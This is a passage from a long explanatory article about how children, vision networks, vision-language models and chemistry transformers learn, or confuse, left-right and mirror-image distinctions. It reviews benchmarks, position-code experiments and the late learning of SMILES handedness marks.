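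Random flipping of training images is a serious rival explanation for some of the evidence above. Lin and colleagues note that engineers train many ImageNet classifiers this way. Jacob and colleagues used a network already trained on ImageNet, and Rajesh and colleagues also used ready-made networks, so flipping may account for part of the mirror confusion in both studies. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can't rule this out, because the untrained network has seen no images at all, flipped or not. Flipping could also have contributed to the jump in AlexNet's tuning index. A direct test would be to train the same design twice on ImageNet, with and without flips, and compare the indices.

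The four networks that Farzmahdi and colleagues trained themselves are more informative. One learned animals and vehicles without augmentation and still developed mirror-symmetric tuning, so flipping isn't necessary. Another learned house numbers with half the images reflected and the same ten labels for reflected and unreflected images, which engineers call random flipping. It developed the tuning when a network trained on ordinary house numbers did not, so flipping is sufficient.

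Training on photographs labelled "horse", in which horses face left about as often as right, teaches a network much the same thing as training on artificially flipped images. Horses really do face both ways, so a network that learns from such photographs to ignore reflection has learned something true about horses, and animals may have come to ignore reflection for the same reason. If an engineer flips every training picture, however, the network also learns to ignore reflection in letters and road signs, even though a d is never a backwards b.

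### Networks trained to detect reflection

Lin and colleagues had shown in 2020 that the opposite training also works, using the network described earlier that detects flipped Instagram photographs. When they removed the photographs with lettering, retrained the network and tested it on the rest, its accuracy on random crops fell only from 80% to 74%. It had learned to use cues such as the watch people usually wear on the left wrist and the particular way they hold a phone to photograph themselves in a mirror.

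Much of this depended on the kind of photograph. On a more varied collection from Flickr, accuracy fell to between 55% and 59%, where chance is 50%. A network trained on portraits reached 81% on similar portraits and 60% on a different set of faces. In a sample of the portraits, about twice as many people parted their hair from left to right as the other way, and more than two thirds looked towards the left. The researchers offer these as preliminary guesses about what the network used.

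Some of the cues came from the camera rather than the scene. A digital camera estimates the full colours of a picture from a mosaic of single-colour sensors, then usually compresses the file. Lin and colleagues asked whether flipping a picture before this processing gives the same result as flipping it afterwards. If the results differ, the processing has left a trace of which way round the picture was. They predicted which combinations of steps would leave a trace, and confirmed the predictions by training networks on random noise, which contains no objects such as watches or shirts to serve as cues. When colour estimation and compression were combined, the trace survived even random cropping.

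The Instagram network began as an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Lin and colleagues expected such a classifier to have no features sensitive to handedness, because the usual training flips images at random. The network acquired such features once the labels depended on direction, as the usefulness explanation predicts for a learner whose early stages still register which way things face. It did so even though its last step before the answer averaged over the whole picture. Averaging removes direction only from features that match a pattern and its mirror image equally well, and training on the new labels favored features that don't, such as one for a shirt that buttons on a particular side.

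## Left–right errors in vision-language models

Vision-language models have to use the words "left" and "right", unlike networks that only sort photographs. In a photograph of a woman facing the camera, her raised hand might be on the right side of the picture. If someone asks where in the picture the hand is, the answer is "on the right". If they ask which hand she is raising, the answer is "her left". But if the photograph shows only her reflection in a mirror, she is really raising her right hand. Someone could also test the model without using words for sides, by showing it the photograph and a flipped copy and asking which one matches a third picture.

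Researchers compare models on standard sets of questions called benchmarks, many of which combine these abilities into a single score for "spatial reasoning". The best models now match adults at some of these abilities but were still doing badly at others when researchers last tested them.

### Matching pictures by orientation

*BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) adapts ten tasks from the NIH Baby Toolbox, an assessment for infants and toddlers released in February 2025. In the Left/Right task, the model has to match objects by the direction they face. The pictures come from video that three young children recorded with head-mounted cameras. The task has about 2,300 test items, each with four pictures.

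| | Accuracy on Left/Right |
|---|---|
| The researchers' own "baby model" | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% |
| Adult volunteers | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.9% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.5% |

GPT-5, a model from 2025, did slightly better than the adults on the orientation test, so the best models no longer fail at it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than guessing on orientation, although it scored 91.2% on the vocabulary test, which involved picking the picture that matched a word. It evidently recognised the objects but not which way they faced. The baby model showed the opposite pattern, scoring 96.4% on orientation but only 32.4% on vocabulary, where guessing gives 25%.

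The baby model is tiny by current standards, and the researchers trained it from scratch on the children's video. Unlike the other models in the table, it had also been trained on about 12,300 examples of the Left/Right task. Its skills didn't transfer well to a version of the benchmark built from adults' head-camera video, where its overall accuracy was 41.1%, against 31.8% for guessing. Its success on the original Left/Right task shows that a small network can learn to match orientation when its training rewards this, much as Lin and colleagues' network learned to spot flipped Instagram photographs.

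The published scores count only correct answers, so they don't show whether the weaker models chose reflections more often than other wrong pictures, which would be mirror-image confusion. The researchers have begun testing children on the same tasks, but expect this to take a couple of years.

### Naming a side of the picture

Two benchmarks test whether a model can tell left from right from the viewer's perspective. CV-Bench includes 383 questions about whether one object in a photograph is to the left or right of another. What'sUp uses staged photographs in which one object is to the left of, to the right of, on or under another, and the model chooses among the four positions. When Kamath, Hessel and Chang introduced What'sUp in 2023, a well-regarded model of the time averaged 56% accuracy, compared with 99% for people.

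*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (November 2026) gives scores for several small open models released in 2025. The table shows only their accuracy on left–right questions.

| | CV-Bench | What'sUp |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.2% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.1% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73.1% | 95.1% |
| InternVL3-2B | 72.1% | 98.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

Left–right errors have largely disappeared from vision-language models. Even a model that runs on a single graphics card can now name the correct side in a simple photograph almost every time, although the smallest models still make many mistakes with the busier photographs in CV-Bench.

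### Taking someone else's viewpoint

Models have much more trouble with a person's own left and right. *MirrorQA* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,549 questions, such as which eye a woman has open or which paw a wolf is raising. The questions aren't about mirrors, despite the benchmark's name. Most have two options, but questions about animals' legs have four. The researchers left out questions that a model could answer from general knowledge, such as which wrist someone's watch is on.

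People answered 99.3% of the questions correctly, and random guessing would score 42.5%. With three worked examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.0% and GPT-5 scored 52.0% on a sample of 500 questions. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) raised the accuracy of a small open model, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, from 46.7% to 65.4%.

A stricter score counts a question as correct only if the model picks the right answer in every order of the options tested. On this measure Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 44.0% and GPT-5 to 34.0%. Guessing also scores lower, because a guesser gets a two-option question right in both orders a quarter of the time and almost never gets a four-option question right in all four orders tested. About three quarters of the questions have two options, so guessing would score about 19%, and both models did better than that.

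A score near 50% can hide a consistent mistake. A model that always answered according to the side of the picture would be right about people with their backs to the camera and wrong about people facing it. Liu and colleagues checked Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors by hand and attributed 55% of them to confusion between the picture's left and right and the person's. In most of the others, the model picked out the wrong limb or part of the body was hidden. A model that uses the wrong frame of reference can still distinguish left from right, as Piaget's younger children could on their own bodies.

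In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called FlipSet to test whether models can work out how something looks from another viewpoint. A toy monkey sits on the far side of a card printed with "81" or a similar string, and the model has to choose what the monkey sees. The options are the string after a half-turn ("18"), the string from the camera's view, a lookalike and an unrelated string. They tested 103 open models but no GPT, Gemini or Claude model, and reported no human score. Average accuracy was 9.0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and the best model got 33.9%. The models chose the camera's view in 75.9% of all their answers, or about 83% of their wrong ones.

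However, the answer key seems to be wrong for some items. If the card shows a d, the key gives p, which is a d after a half-turn. That would be correct if the card lay flat on a table between the monkey and the camera, but Wang and colleagues describe it as standing upright with its back to the monkey. The monkey would then see a blank card or, if the card were see-through, the left–right reflection of the d, which is b. In one of their examples, a model shown a q answered p, which is what the monkey would see through the card, but the researchers counted it as an error.

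The low scores on FlipSet are therefore weak evidence that models can't take another viewpoint. A second experiment asked 24 of the models to rotate the string without having to work out the monkey's viewpoint. They averaged 26.1%, about chance, though they were 90.4% accurate at judging whether the monkey's view differed from the camera's. The strongest models did better, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B got half of the rotations right. Most of these open models evidently couldn't rotate text, and that alone would have made them fail the monkey questions regardless of how the card stood.

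There is much less evidence about the leading models of late 2026. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (October 2026) includes some of their answers to questions about frames of reference. In one question, the model had to say which side of a person faced the camera. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered "left", but Claude Opus 5.5 answered "back". In another, the model saw two views of a room, was told that an open cupboard faced north, and had to work out the direction of the cooking area. GPT-6 Astra got this right, while Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash got it wrong. The researchers chose these examples and ran each once, so they show that such errors still happen but not how often.

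The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers may matter too. *S-Mind* (November 2026), a paper on spatial reasoning, ran GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 at a low effort setting, so its scores may understate what the models can do.

### Working out what a mirror shows

The reflective-surface benchmark of Yin and colleagues, described earlier, includes a task in which the model must work out where objects really are from their reflections. An answer counts as correct only if it gets left–right, up–down and near–far all right. The researchers marked the mirrors for the models, so failing to notice a mirror shouldn't explain the errors. The table gives scores from October 2026. Both the people and the models had depth maps along with the photographs.

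| | All eight tasks | Real positions from reflections |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.7% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.1% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.7% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1% | 19.1% |
| Guessing | 14.1% | 3.7% |

General progress had not fixed the models' difficulty with working out real positions. Gemini 3.8 Flash did no better at this than Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it did much better at several other tasks, such as choosing the next movement towards an object (39.6% against 12.3%).

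Scores on this task understate how often a model gets each direction right, because a mistake about any one direction makes the whole answer wrong. Guessing among three options for each of three directions would score 1/27, or 3.7%. A model that got each direction right 55% of the time, independently, would get all three right about 17% of the time. The score also doesn't show which direction the model got wrong.

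*MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can use a mirror to guide an action. Each of 18 models controlled a simulated hand and had to move it, step by step, to a mark on its own simulated body. People always succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 17.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 15.5%, and an agent moving at random 1.5%. All the models dated from 2025 or earlier.

These failures needn't involve left and right. A flat mirror reverses only the direction towards and away from the glass, so when you face it and move your hand to the left, the hand in the mirror moves to your left too.

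### Expecting the usual instead of looking

By convention, a chest X-ray appears as if the viewer were facing the patient, so the patient's right lung is on the viewer's left. A model that confuses the patient's left and right with the viewer's could report a fracture on the wrong side. The position-code researchers add that some pictures, including many selfies and some radiographs, have already been flipped, and that a program acting on a left–right answer must account for this.

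In *Your Other Left!* (2025), Wolf and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Pixtral and Janus-Pro about the relative positions of structures in medical images. All four did badly. Putting letters, numbers or coloured markers on the structures helped somewhat, but the models still did worse than they did with ordinary pictures. They seemed to rely more on general knowledge of where organs usually are than on the image. This works for most patients, but it fails for the rare people whose organs mirror the usual layout and for scans flipped by mistake. These models are now old, so the study is more useful for deciding what a hospital should check than for estimating how often current models fail.

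Users of DALL-E 3 and other image generators of that period noticed a similar problem. When they asked for a picture of someone writing with their left hand, they usually got a right-handed writer. Most people write with their right hand, so a generator that follows its training pictures too closely will tend to draw right-handers. These observations were informal, and they are poor evidence about current generators, which have improved greatly since.

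A single picture of the wrong hand can't show which mistake an image generator made, so a good test would request left-handed and right-handed writers equally often, in many different scenes, and count the results. A generator that ignored the word "left" would draw right-handers whichever hand the user asked for. One that treated "left" as the left side of the picture would draw the correct hand when the writer faced away from the viewer and the wrong hand when the writer faced the viewer.

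Models can also do well on a benchmark by guessing likely answers without using the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) reported that leading models scored surprisingly well on image benchmarks when they received no images, and even described images they had not been shown. Researchers therefore need to check how well people or models do without the image. When Liu and colleagues showed people only the questions from their benchmark, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 40.5%, so the questions alone don't reveal the answers.

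*Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) compared 14 models' answers to real pictures with their answers to a blank one. Every capable model used the image for left–right questions, but the models' up–down answers were based largely on expectation. A likely reason is that lamps are usually above tables, while a cup is about as likely to be on either side of a plate. On simple tabletop photographs, though, the models did use the image to tell "on" from "under". People find up–down pairs easier to tell apart than left–right pairs, but a model could show the same advantage by guessing from what is usual.

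### Reversing the position code

A vision-language model could use three sources of information to tell which side of a plate a cup is on. The first is the pixels, which may look different after a reflection, as a face in profile does. The second is the vision encoder's position code. The third is the fixed order in which the language model receives the patches, along with its own position numbers. Flipping a picture changes all three, so it can't show which one the model relies on. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* changed them separately.

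Their main experiment worked like this:

1. The grid of patches has W columns, numbered from 0 to W − 1.
2. The researchers replace each column number w with W − 1 − w, without changing any pixels. With eight columns, a cup in column 1 gets the code for column 6, and a plate in column 5 gets the code for column 2.
3. They ask the model whether the cup is to the left or right of the plate.
4. They flip the actual picture, restore the normal codes, ask again and compare the two answers.

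If the model relies on the position code, it should answer "right" both times, even though the cup in step 3 is still on the left. On CV-Bench, the two answers matched on 84.3% of questions for InternVL3-2B, 89.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 93.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Without the edit, the answers to the original and flipped pictures matched on only 6% to 20% of questions.

Some effect was to be expected, because a transformer processes a patch in nearly the same way wherever it lies, apart from the code for its position. The experiment shows how much the answer depends on that code. But with only two options, any edit that changes the answer produces the opposite one, so simply damaging the code could also create matches. The researchers ran several controls to check for this.

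| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Make the same edit, but ask about up and down | Under 8% of answers changed, against at least 83% for left and right |
| Flip the pixels but keep each patch's original code | 76–91% of answers no longer matched those for the flipped picture |
| Reverse the position numbers in the language model instead | At most 2.8% of answers changed |
| Remove the left–right part of the encoder's code | Left–right accuracy fell to 48–50%, while up–down accuracy changed by less than 6 points |
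| Make the main edit on What'sUp, which has four options | 99–100% of answers changed, and 72–95% changed to the opposite side |
| Shift the code sideways by half the picture | 78–84% of left–right answers changed |

The first five controls support the conclusion that these models get left–right information mainly from the encoder's position code. Reversing the language model's position numbers is a weak test for the Qwen2.5 models, which barely use them for this, but changing the order of the patches also had little effect. The sideways shift is harder to interpret because it swaps the two halves of the picture without reflecting them, so a cup on the left and a plate on the right change places, as they would in a reflection.

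The researchers shuffled the columns of the code at random to separate the effect of the objects' order from the effect of damaging the code. Shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects changed 19 to 31 percentage points more answers than shuffles that kept it, but shuffles that kept the order still changed 17% to 44% of answers. The models therefore tend to follow the objects' order in the code, but part of the 84.3–93.2% comes from disrupting the code.

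The edit had side effects that support both parts of this explanation. Two of the models became 16 to 18 percentage points less accurate at counting objects, while a real flip did not affect their counting. When asked to read one printed word, they never got it right, but about a third of their attempts began with the word's last letters in reverse order.

Reversing the vertical part of the code changed only about 51% to 70% of up–down answers on CV-Bench. This fits the finding that up–down answers depend partly on expectation, though a model that answered at random after the edit would also change about half of its answers. The largest model in the study had only about eight billion weights, so leading models may work differently.

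The position code can guide left–right answers only if the network treats the code's two ends differently. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trace one way this can happen. CLIP-style models learn by matching pictures with captions, and the researchers trained small ones on artificial scenes with objects in a row. Together, the position codes and object codes created a gradient in attention from one side to the other. When the researchers removed this asymmetry, the models became worse at telling left from right, as we would expect from the symmetry argument about brains.

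### When the same answer fits both objects

If the encoder records direction this well, the remaining errors probably arise later. To find the cause, the position-code researchers asked each CV-Bench question again with the two objects swapped. A model that is consistently wrong about the layout, and says the cup is to the left of the plate, should then say the plate is to the right of the cup. But in the three models they tested, the answer stayed the same after the swap for 64% to 93% of the left–right and up–down errors. For example, a model would say that the cup was to the left of the plate and also that the plate was to the left of the cup.

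One possible cause of left–right errors is a bias toward one of the two words. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "left" to 71% of the left–right questions, though "left" was correct for only 48%. When given a blank grey picture instead, it repeated its answer on 93% of the left–right questions it had got wrong, compared with 63% of those it had got right. A bias toward "left" therefore explains many of its left–right errors. InternVL3-2B showed no such difference between wrong and right answers, so its errors need another explanation.

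A model may also find both objects but mix up which one the question is about. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) traces how a language model assigns each object its role in the relation, by copying internal signals from one run of the model into another. Or the model may ignore the second object and report which half of the picture the first one is in. If the cup and the plate are both in the left half, such a model will answer "left" for both. Piaget's younger children had a similar difficulty with the middle of three objects in a row. The swap test can't distinguish these explanations or rule out that the model failed to find one of the objects.

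Direction can also be lost when a program scores how well a picture matches a caption. *Readout Blindness* (2026) shows that some scoring rules can't distinguish direction even when the encoder has recorded it. For example, a rule that adds up how well the cup and the plate each match the picture will give "a cup to the left of a plate" the same score as "a plate to the left of a cup". Adding up the ink in the two halves of a b or d loses direction in the same way. The researchers changed only the scoring rule, with no further training, and recovered direction from the same encoders on most of their test sets. A low score on such a test therefore doesn't show that the encoder failed to record which side the cup was on.

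One experiment in the position-code study supports the same conclusion. SpatialLadder is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra training on spatial questions, and it is more accurate than the original on CV-Bench. Combining SpatialLadder's language model with the original's vision encoder kept the whole improvement. The opposite combination was less accurate than the original model, perhaps because the two parts were no longer compatible. In this case, at least, the model got better at left and right by making better use of what the encoder already recorded.

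## Handedness of molecules in models that read chemical text

Researchers train some AI models only on molecules written as strings of letters and symbols, and these models also learn handedness late. A symmetrical brain or experience of seeing objects from both sides can't explain the delay, because the models have neither. Flipped training data can't explain it either, because the researchers rewrite each string in ways that preserve the molecule's handedness.

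### A drug with two mirror-image forms

A carbon atom can bond to four neighbours, which sit around it at the corners of a triangular pyramid. If all four are different, the arrangement is handed, so a molecule with one such carbon atom comes in two mirror-image forms, which chemists call enantiomers. The distances between atoms are the same in both forms, just as the distances between corresponding points are the same in the letters b and d. But the proteins in our bodies are handed too, so the two forms can fit them differently, as left and right hands do the same glove.

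In the late 1950s doctors prescribed thalidomide as a sedative and for morning sickness, and it caused severe limb malformations in babies. The drug on sale was a mixture of its two mirror-image forms, S and R. Blaschke and colleagues reported in 1979 that only the S form caused malformations in animals, according to *Understanding the Thalidomide Chirality in Biological Processes by the Self-disproportionation of Enantiomers*. But selling the R form alone might not have prevented the disaster, because the two forms turn into each other in the body. *The contribution of cyclic imide stereoisomers on cereblon-dependent activity* gives a half-life of 2.3 hours for this process in human blood, so it is hard to attribute a particular effect to either form.

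### How a line of text records handedness

SMILES notation describes a molecule in a single line of text. Letters stand for atoms, brackets enclose branches, and most hydrogen atoms are left out. The amino acid alanine is written `NC(C)C(=O)O`. Its central carbon atom has four neighbours: a nitrogen atom, a hydrogen atom, a methyl group (the `C` in brackets) and an acid group (`C(=O)O`).

That string doesn't specify which mirror-image form it describes. To do so, a chemist adds @ or @@ to the central carbon. The manual chapter *SMILES* explains the rule. Imagine looking towards the central atom from the neighbour that comes first in the string. The mark @ means that the other three neighbours, in the order they appear, run anticlockwise, and @@ means that they run clockwise. The chapter gives these strings for the two forms of alanine, L and D:

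| String | Order of the neighbours | Form |
|---|---|---|
| `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O` | Nitrogen, hydrogen, methyl, acid | L |
| `N[C@H](C(=O)O)C` | Nitrogen, hydrogen, acid, methyl | L |
| `N[C@H](C)C(=O)O` | Nitrogen, hydrogen, methyl, acid | D |
| `N[C@@H](C(=O)O)C` | Nitrogen, hydrogen, acid, methyl | D |

The second and third strings both contain @ but describe opposite forms. Swapping two of three neighbours in the list turns a clockwise order into an anticlockwise one, although nothing in the molecule has moved. Depth-First's *Stereochemistry and Atom Parity in SMILES* (2020) gives the rule that swapping two neighbours in the string requires changing the mark. A second swap changes it back. Four neighbours can be listed in 24 orders, and for either form, 12 of these need @ and 12 need @@, so the mark alone does not indicate a molecule's handedness.

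Most molecules have many valid SMILES strings, so chemistry software chooses one as the standard. Researchers can train a network to read a randomly chosen string for a molecule and write the standard one. To write an atom's handedness mark correctly, the network has to work out whether the two strings list the atom's neighbours in orders that differ by an odd or an even number of swaps. The mark changes only if the number is odd. Long branches may separate these neighbours in the string.

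### The first evidence of late learning

In *Difficulty in chirality recognition for Transformer architectures learning chemical structures*, Yoshikai, Mizuno and colleagues (2024) were the first to find that transformers learn handedness late. They trained a transformer on this translation task with about 30 million molecules. It soon got nearly every character right, but a translation counted as correct only if the whole string was correct.

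The researchers ran the training 28 times, using 14 sets of random starting weights and two orders of the training data. In many runs, accuracy rose without stalling. In others, it stayed at about 60% from around step 10,000 to step 70,000 (a step is one adjustment of the weights). It then either rose sharply to nearly 100% or stayed low until training ended at step 80,000. Whether a run stalled seemed to depend on its starting weights, not on the order of the data.

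Most wrong translations during a stall were wrong only because the network had written @ for @@ or the reverse. It made both mistakes, so it wasn't just choosing the more common mark. Some runs still stalled when the two marks were about equally common in the training data. Even in runs without a stall, the network learned the marks more slowly than most other characters.

Yoshikai and colleagues left out half of the molecules without handedness marks, so that handedness came up more often, but this did not speed up learning. Changing the order of operations inside each layer did speed it up and greatly reduced stalling. But the network then learned everything faster, and it still learned the marks more slowly than the rest.

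The researchers also trained networks to translate from InChI, another text notation, into SMILES and saw the same stalls. They concluded that the difficulty comes from the transformer rather than the grammar of SMILES. This experiment can't fully separate the two, because the network still had to write its answers in SMILES, with @ and @@ in the right places.

### A sudden jump during training

*From Syntax to Semantics* (Li, Yoshikai and colleagues, 2026) followed the process more closely in three networks, with 52 to 83 million weights, trained on more than 200 million molecules from the ZINC and PubChem databases. In each network, an encoder compressed the input string into a list of 512 numbers, and a decoder wrote the standard string from that list. All three stalled and then improved suddenly, so using a larger network didn't prevent the stall.

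The researchers studied the middle-sized network in most detail, saving a copy every 500 steps around the jump. For more than 30,000 steps, its accuracy on @ and @@ stayed between about 40% and 50%. A network could do about that well by guessing, or by copying the marks from the input without checking the order of the neighbours.

At step 39,000, just before the jump, the network correctly translated 98.5% of short ZINC molecules without handedness marks but only 45.5% of those with them. Nearly 98% of its wrong answers on the marked molecules were wrong only in the marks. By step 48,000, it translated 91.7% of the marked molecules correctly. Its uncertainty about each mark fell from about 1.7 to 1.1, on a scale where 1 is certainty and 2 is an even choice between two options.

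SMILES also has marks for which side of a double bond an atom lies on. These describe a spatial arrangement that reflection doesn't change. The network learned them smoothly from the start, so it didn't have trouble with spatial information in general. Li and colleagues point out that these marks also follow a simpler rule that involves only the atoms next to the double bond. The comparison therefore can't show whether handedness was hard because it involves reflection or because it depends on more of the string.

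In the encoder, the numbers representing the handedness marks shrank just before the jump and then grew larger than before, while the numbers for other symbols changed steadily. Attention to the marks rose sharply in some parts of the encoder's last two layers, but attention in the decoder barely changed. Li and colleagues suggest that the network broke down an incomplete representation of the marks and rebuilt it. That is plausible, but these measurements show only that the representation changed.

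To find out which half of the network had learned about handedness, the researchers combined encoders and decoders from before and after the jump. The table gives accuracy on short ZINC molecules with marks.

| Encoder | Decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Before | 45.5% |
| Before | After | 48.5% |
| After | Before | 66.7% |
| After | After | 91.7% |

Pairing the new encoder with the old decoder improved accuracy much more than pairing the old encoder with the new decoder, so Li and colleagues conclude that the change happened mainly in the encoder. But the new encoder alone provided less than half of the full improvement, so the decoder must also have learned to use what the encoder now recorded. On short PubChem molecules, accuracy rose from 43.2% to 50.3% with only the encoder replaced, and to 75.5% with both replaced.

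Li and colleagues then disabled parts of the network to test which were necessary. Each encoder layer has eight attention heads, which work in parallel and can each focus on different symbols. The researchers disabled the three heads whose attention to the marks had changed most during the jump, and compared the effect with that of disabling three other heads in the same layers. The table again shows accuracy on short ZINC molecules with marks.

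| Stage of training | All heads working | Three handedness heads disabled | Three other heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 39,000 (before the jump) | 45.5% | 44.7% | 46.0% |
| Step 48,000 (after the jump) | 91.7% | 75.8% | 89.7% |
| Step 700,000 (end of training) | 99.9% | 75.7% | 99.9% |

Disabling the three heads made almost no difference before the jump and a large difference afterwards. At the end of training, nearly 99% of the mistranslations this caused were wrong only in the marks. Disabling any one of the three lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at most, so the other two can largely compensate for its loss. Even with all three disabled, the network did far better than before the jump, which means other parts also help it handle handedness.

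Much larger general-purpose models now do a harder task that includes handedness. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?*, gave nine leading models drawings of 300 molecules, many from research papers, and asked for the position of every atom. The models could run code and look at what they had built. Each model got between 26.3% and 85.0% right. An answer passed only if the atoms, bonds and handedness were all correct, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model had trouble with handedness.

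### Building the mirror rule into a model

Engineers can also design a network so that it must treat mirror-image molecules as opposites. Xie, Wang and Qiu (2026) did this in *GSF-χ* for one of their network's outputs but not for another. Their network reads the three-dimensional positions of atoms instead of SMILES strings.

Since distances are the same for both forms, the network also receives a sign, +1 or −1, for each handed part of the molecule. *Rem3Di* (Wedig, Burton and colleagues, 2026) explains how to calculate such a sign from three directions a, b and c. The quantity c · (a × b) stays the same when the molecule is rotated but changes sign when it is reflected. It is the three-dimensional version of the area formula that gives +1 for the letter b and −1 for the letter d. When Xie and colleagues removed the sign from their network's input, its predictions of properties that depend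 on handedness fell to chance.

The network's two outputs predict which way a molecule rotates polarised light and whether each peak in a certain light-absorption spectrum is positive or negative. Both properties reverse in the mirror-image molecule. For the peaks, the network calculates its internal result twice, once with the true sign and once with the opposite sign, and takes half the difference. If the results are 5 and 1, the answer is (5 − 1)/2 = 2. For the mirror-image molecule, the results swap, giving (1 − 5)/2 = −2. The peak predictions for the two molecules must therefore be opposite, whatever the network has learned.

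The researchers tested this network and two earlier ones on 283 mirror-image pairs.

| Network and prediction | Pairs given opposite answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ECDFormer, light rotation | 0% | 50.0% |
| ChiDeK, light rotation | 78.7% | 57.7% |
| GSF-χ, light rotation (no constraint) | 78.8% | 73.1% |
| ChiDeK, peak signs | 73.4% | 62.1% |
| GSF-χ, peak signs (built-in constraint) | 100% | 72.8% |

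ECDFormer predicted the same direction of light rotation for both molecules in every mirror-image pair, so it was right exactly half the time. GSF-χ was perfectly consistent only where the constraint forced it to be. Without the constraint, it was no more consistent than ChiDeK, but it was right more often.

The constrained predictions were consistent, but more than a quarter of them were wrong, because a network under this constraint that gets one molecule wrong must also get its mirror image wrong. The constraint lowered accuracy by about 5% when the training data included both members of each pair, but raised it when mirror-image examples were scarce.

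Learning alone can still produce nearly perfect results, as it did for Li and colleagues' network on short molecules. But that network had over 200 million molecules to learn from, while Xie and colleagues trained theirs for these predictions on only 952. A lack of data may therefore partly explain why the unconstrained output was inconsistent.

### How far the resemblance to children goes

Children also learn the shapes of letters before they can reliably tell b from d. The chemistry networks mastered handedness late even though they have no symmetrical brain and no experience of seeing things from both sides. Ignoring handedness never helped them either, since a wrong mark counted as an error from the first step of training. The late age at which children master mirror pairs is therefore, by itself, weak evidence for the explanations based on brains or on usefulness. Those explanations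 need more specific evidence, such as the recordings from monkeys' brains.

Late, sudden learning also occurs in tasks unrelated to handedness. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on exercises such as adding each number in a list to the one before it, and these networks stalled before improving suddenly. During the stall they got the easy parts right, such as the first answer, which only required copying a number. The main obstacle was learning which numbers to attend to, and the networks learned faster when the researchers strengthened attention to the right ones. The chemistry networks may have stalled for a similar reason, since they have to find four neighbours scattered through a string.

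The change looks more gradual in children, whose group average scores rise over several years. But the average would rise gradually even if each child improved suddenly at a different age, so researchers would need to test the same children repeatedly to make a fair comparison.

It is also unclear whether the networks were confusing mirror images. One wrong mark produces the mirror image if the molecule has only one mark. If it has two, producing the mirror image usually takes two wrong marks, and one wrong mark produces a molecule with different distances between its atoms. Yoshikai and colleagues counted all these mistakes together. A network that chose each of two marks at random would write the correct molecule 25% of the time, its mirror image 25% of the time and some other molecule 50% of the time. A network that represented the molecule's shape but not its handedness would always write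 either the correct molecule or its mirror image. Counting the three kinds of answer separately would show which of these two patterns a stalled network's answers resemble.

Even a network that translates perfectly may have learned nothing about space. It can get every mark right by tracking swaps, and the rule would be the same if @ meant clockwise and @@ anticlockwise. Li and colleagues accordingly describe their result as evidence that the network can resolve the marks in SMILES, not that it applies chemists' rules about handedness. Like the listeners on Gardner's distant planet, such a network could distinguish the two forms without having learned which is which.

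## From shared errors to shared concepts

Children and the chemistry networks both master handedness late. Vision networks, like cells in a monkey's brain, respond more similarly to left–right mirror images than to up–down ones. These similarities could be read as evidence that machines are acquiring human concepts. But vision-language models have also often failed to say which hand a person facing the camera has raised, which could be read as evidence that machine concepts are nothing like ours.

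### Two arguments and their assumptions

The argument from shared errors runs as follows:

1. People who are learning a concept make a characteristic pattern of errors.
2. A model makes the same pattern of errors on the same tasks.
3. In people, the pattern comes from how they represent the concept.
4. The same pattern in a model probably has the same cause.
5. So the model probably has the human concept, or an early version of it.

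*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) makes a similar argument about everyday reasoning. People who correctly apply an "if P, then Q" rule in one setting often misapply it in another. Language models make similar errors, which the paper treats as a sign that they and people share mechanisms.

The argument from unlike errors runs the other way:

1. People who have a concept seldom fail certain tasks.
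2. A model often fails them.
3. The failures come from the model's concept, and not from something else the tasks require.
4. A learner on the way to the human concept would fail in the ways people do at some age.
5. So the model has a different concept.

Both arguments go beyond the test scores, and the table shows what each has to assume.

| | Argument from shared errors | Argument from unlike errors |
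|---|---|---|
| Causes | The error has only one likely cause | Only a different concept could cause the failure |
| Tasks | The task tests the same thing in people and models | The task makes no extra demands on the model |
| Development | The model reached the error by a similar route, or the route doesn't matter | Every route to the human concept passes through the human stages |

### One error, several causes

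A child, an adult with brain damage and a neural network could all give the same wrong answers on a test of letter names, for different reasons. A child learning the letters for the first time may call a b "dee" because they can't remember which name goes with which direction. Some adults lose the ability to tell mirror images apart after damage to the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain. *Interpreting the orientation of objects* cites a study of such patients in which trouble with mirror images and trouble with other changes of orientation were linked to damage in different small regions. A network will mix up b and d if it was trained on randomly flipped pictures.

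The error also doesn't show that the concept is missing. A child who calls b "dee" may know that letters stand for sounds and that a letter stays the same when someone prints it larger. Such a child has the concept of a letter but is wrong about which letter this is.

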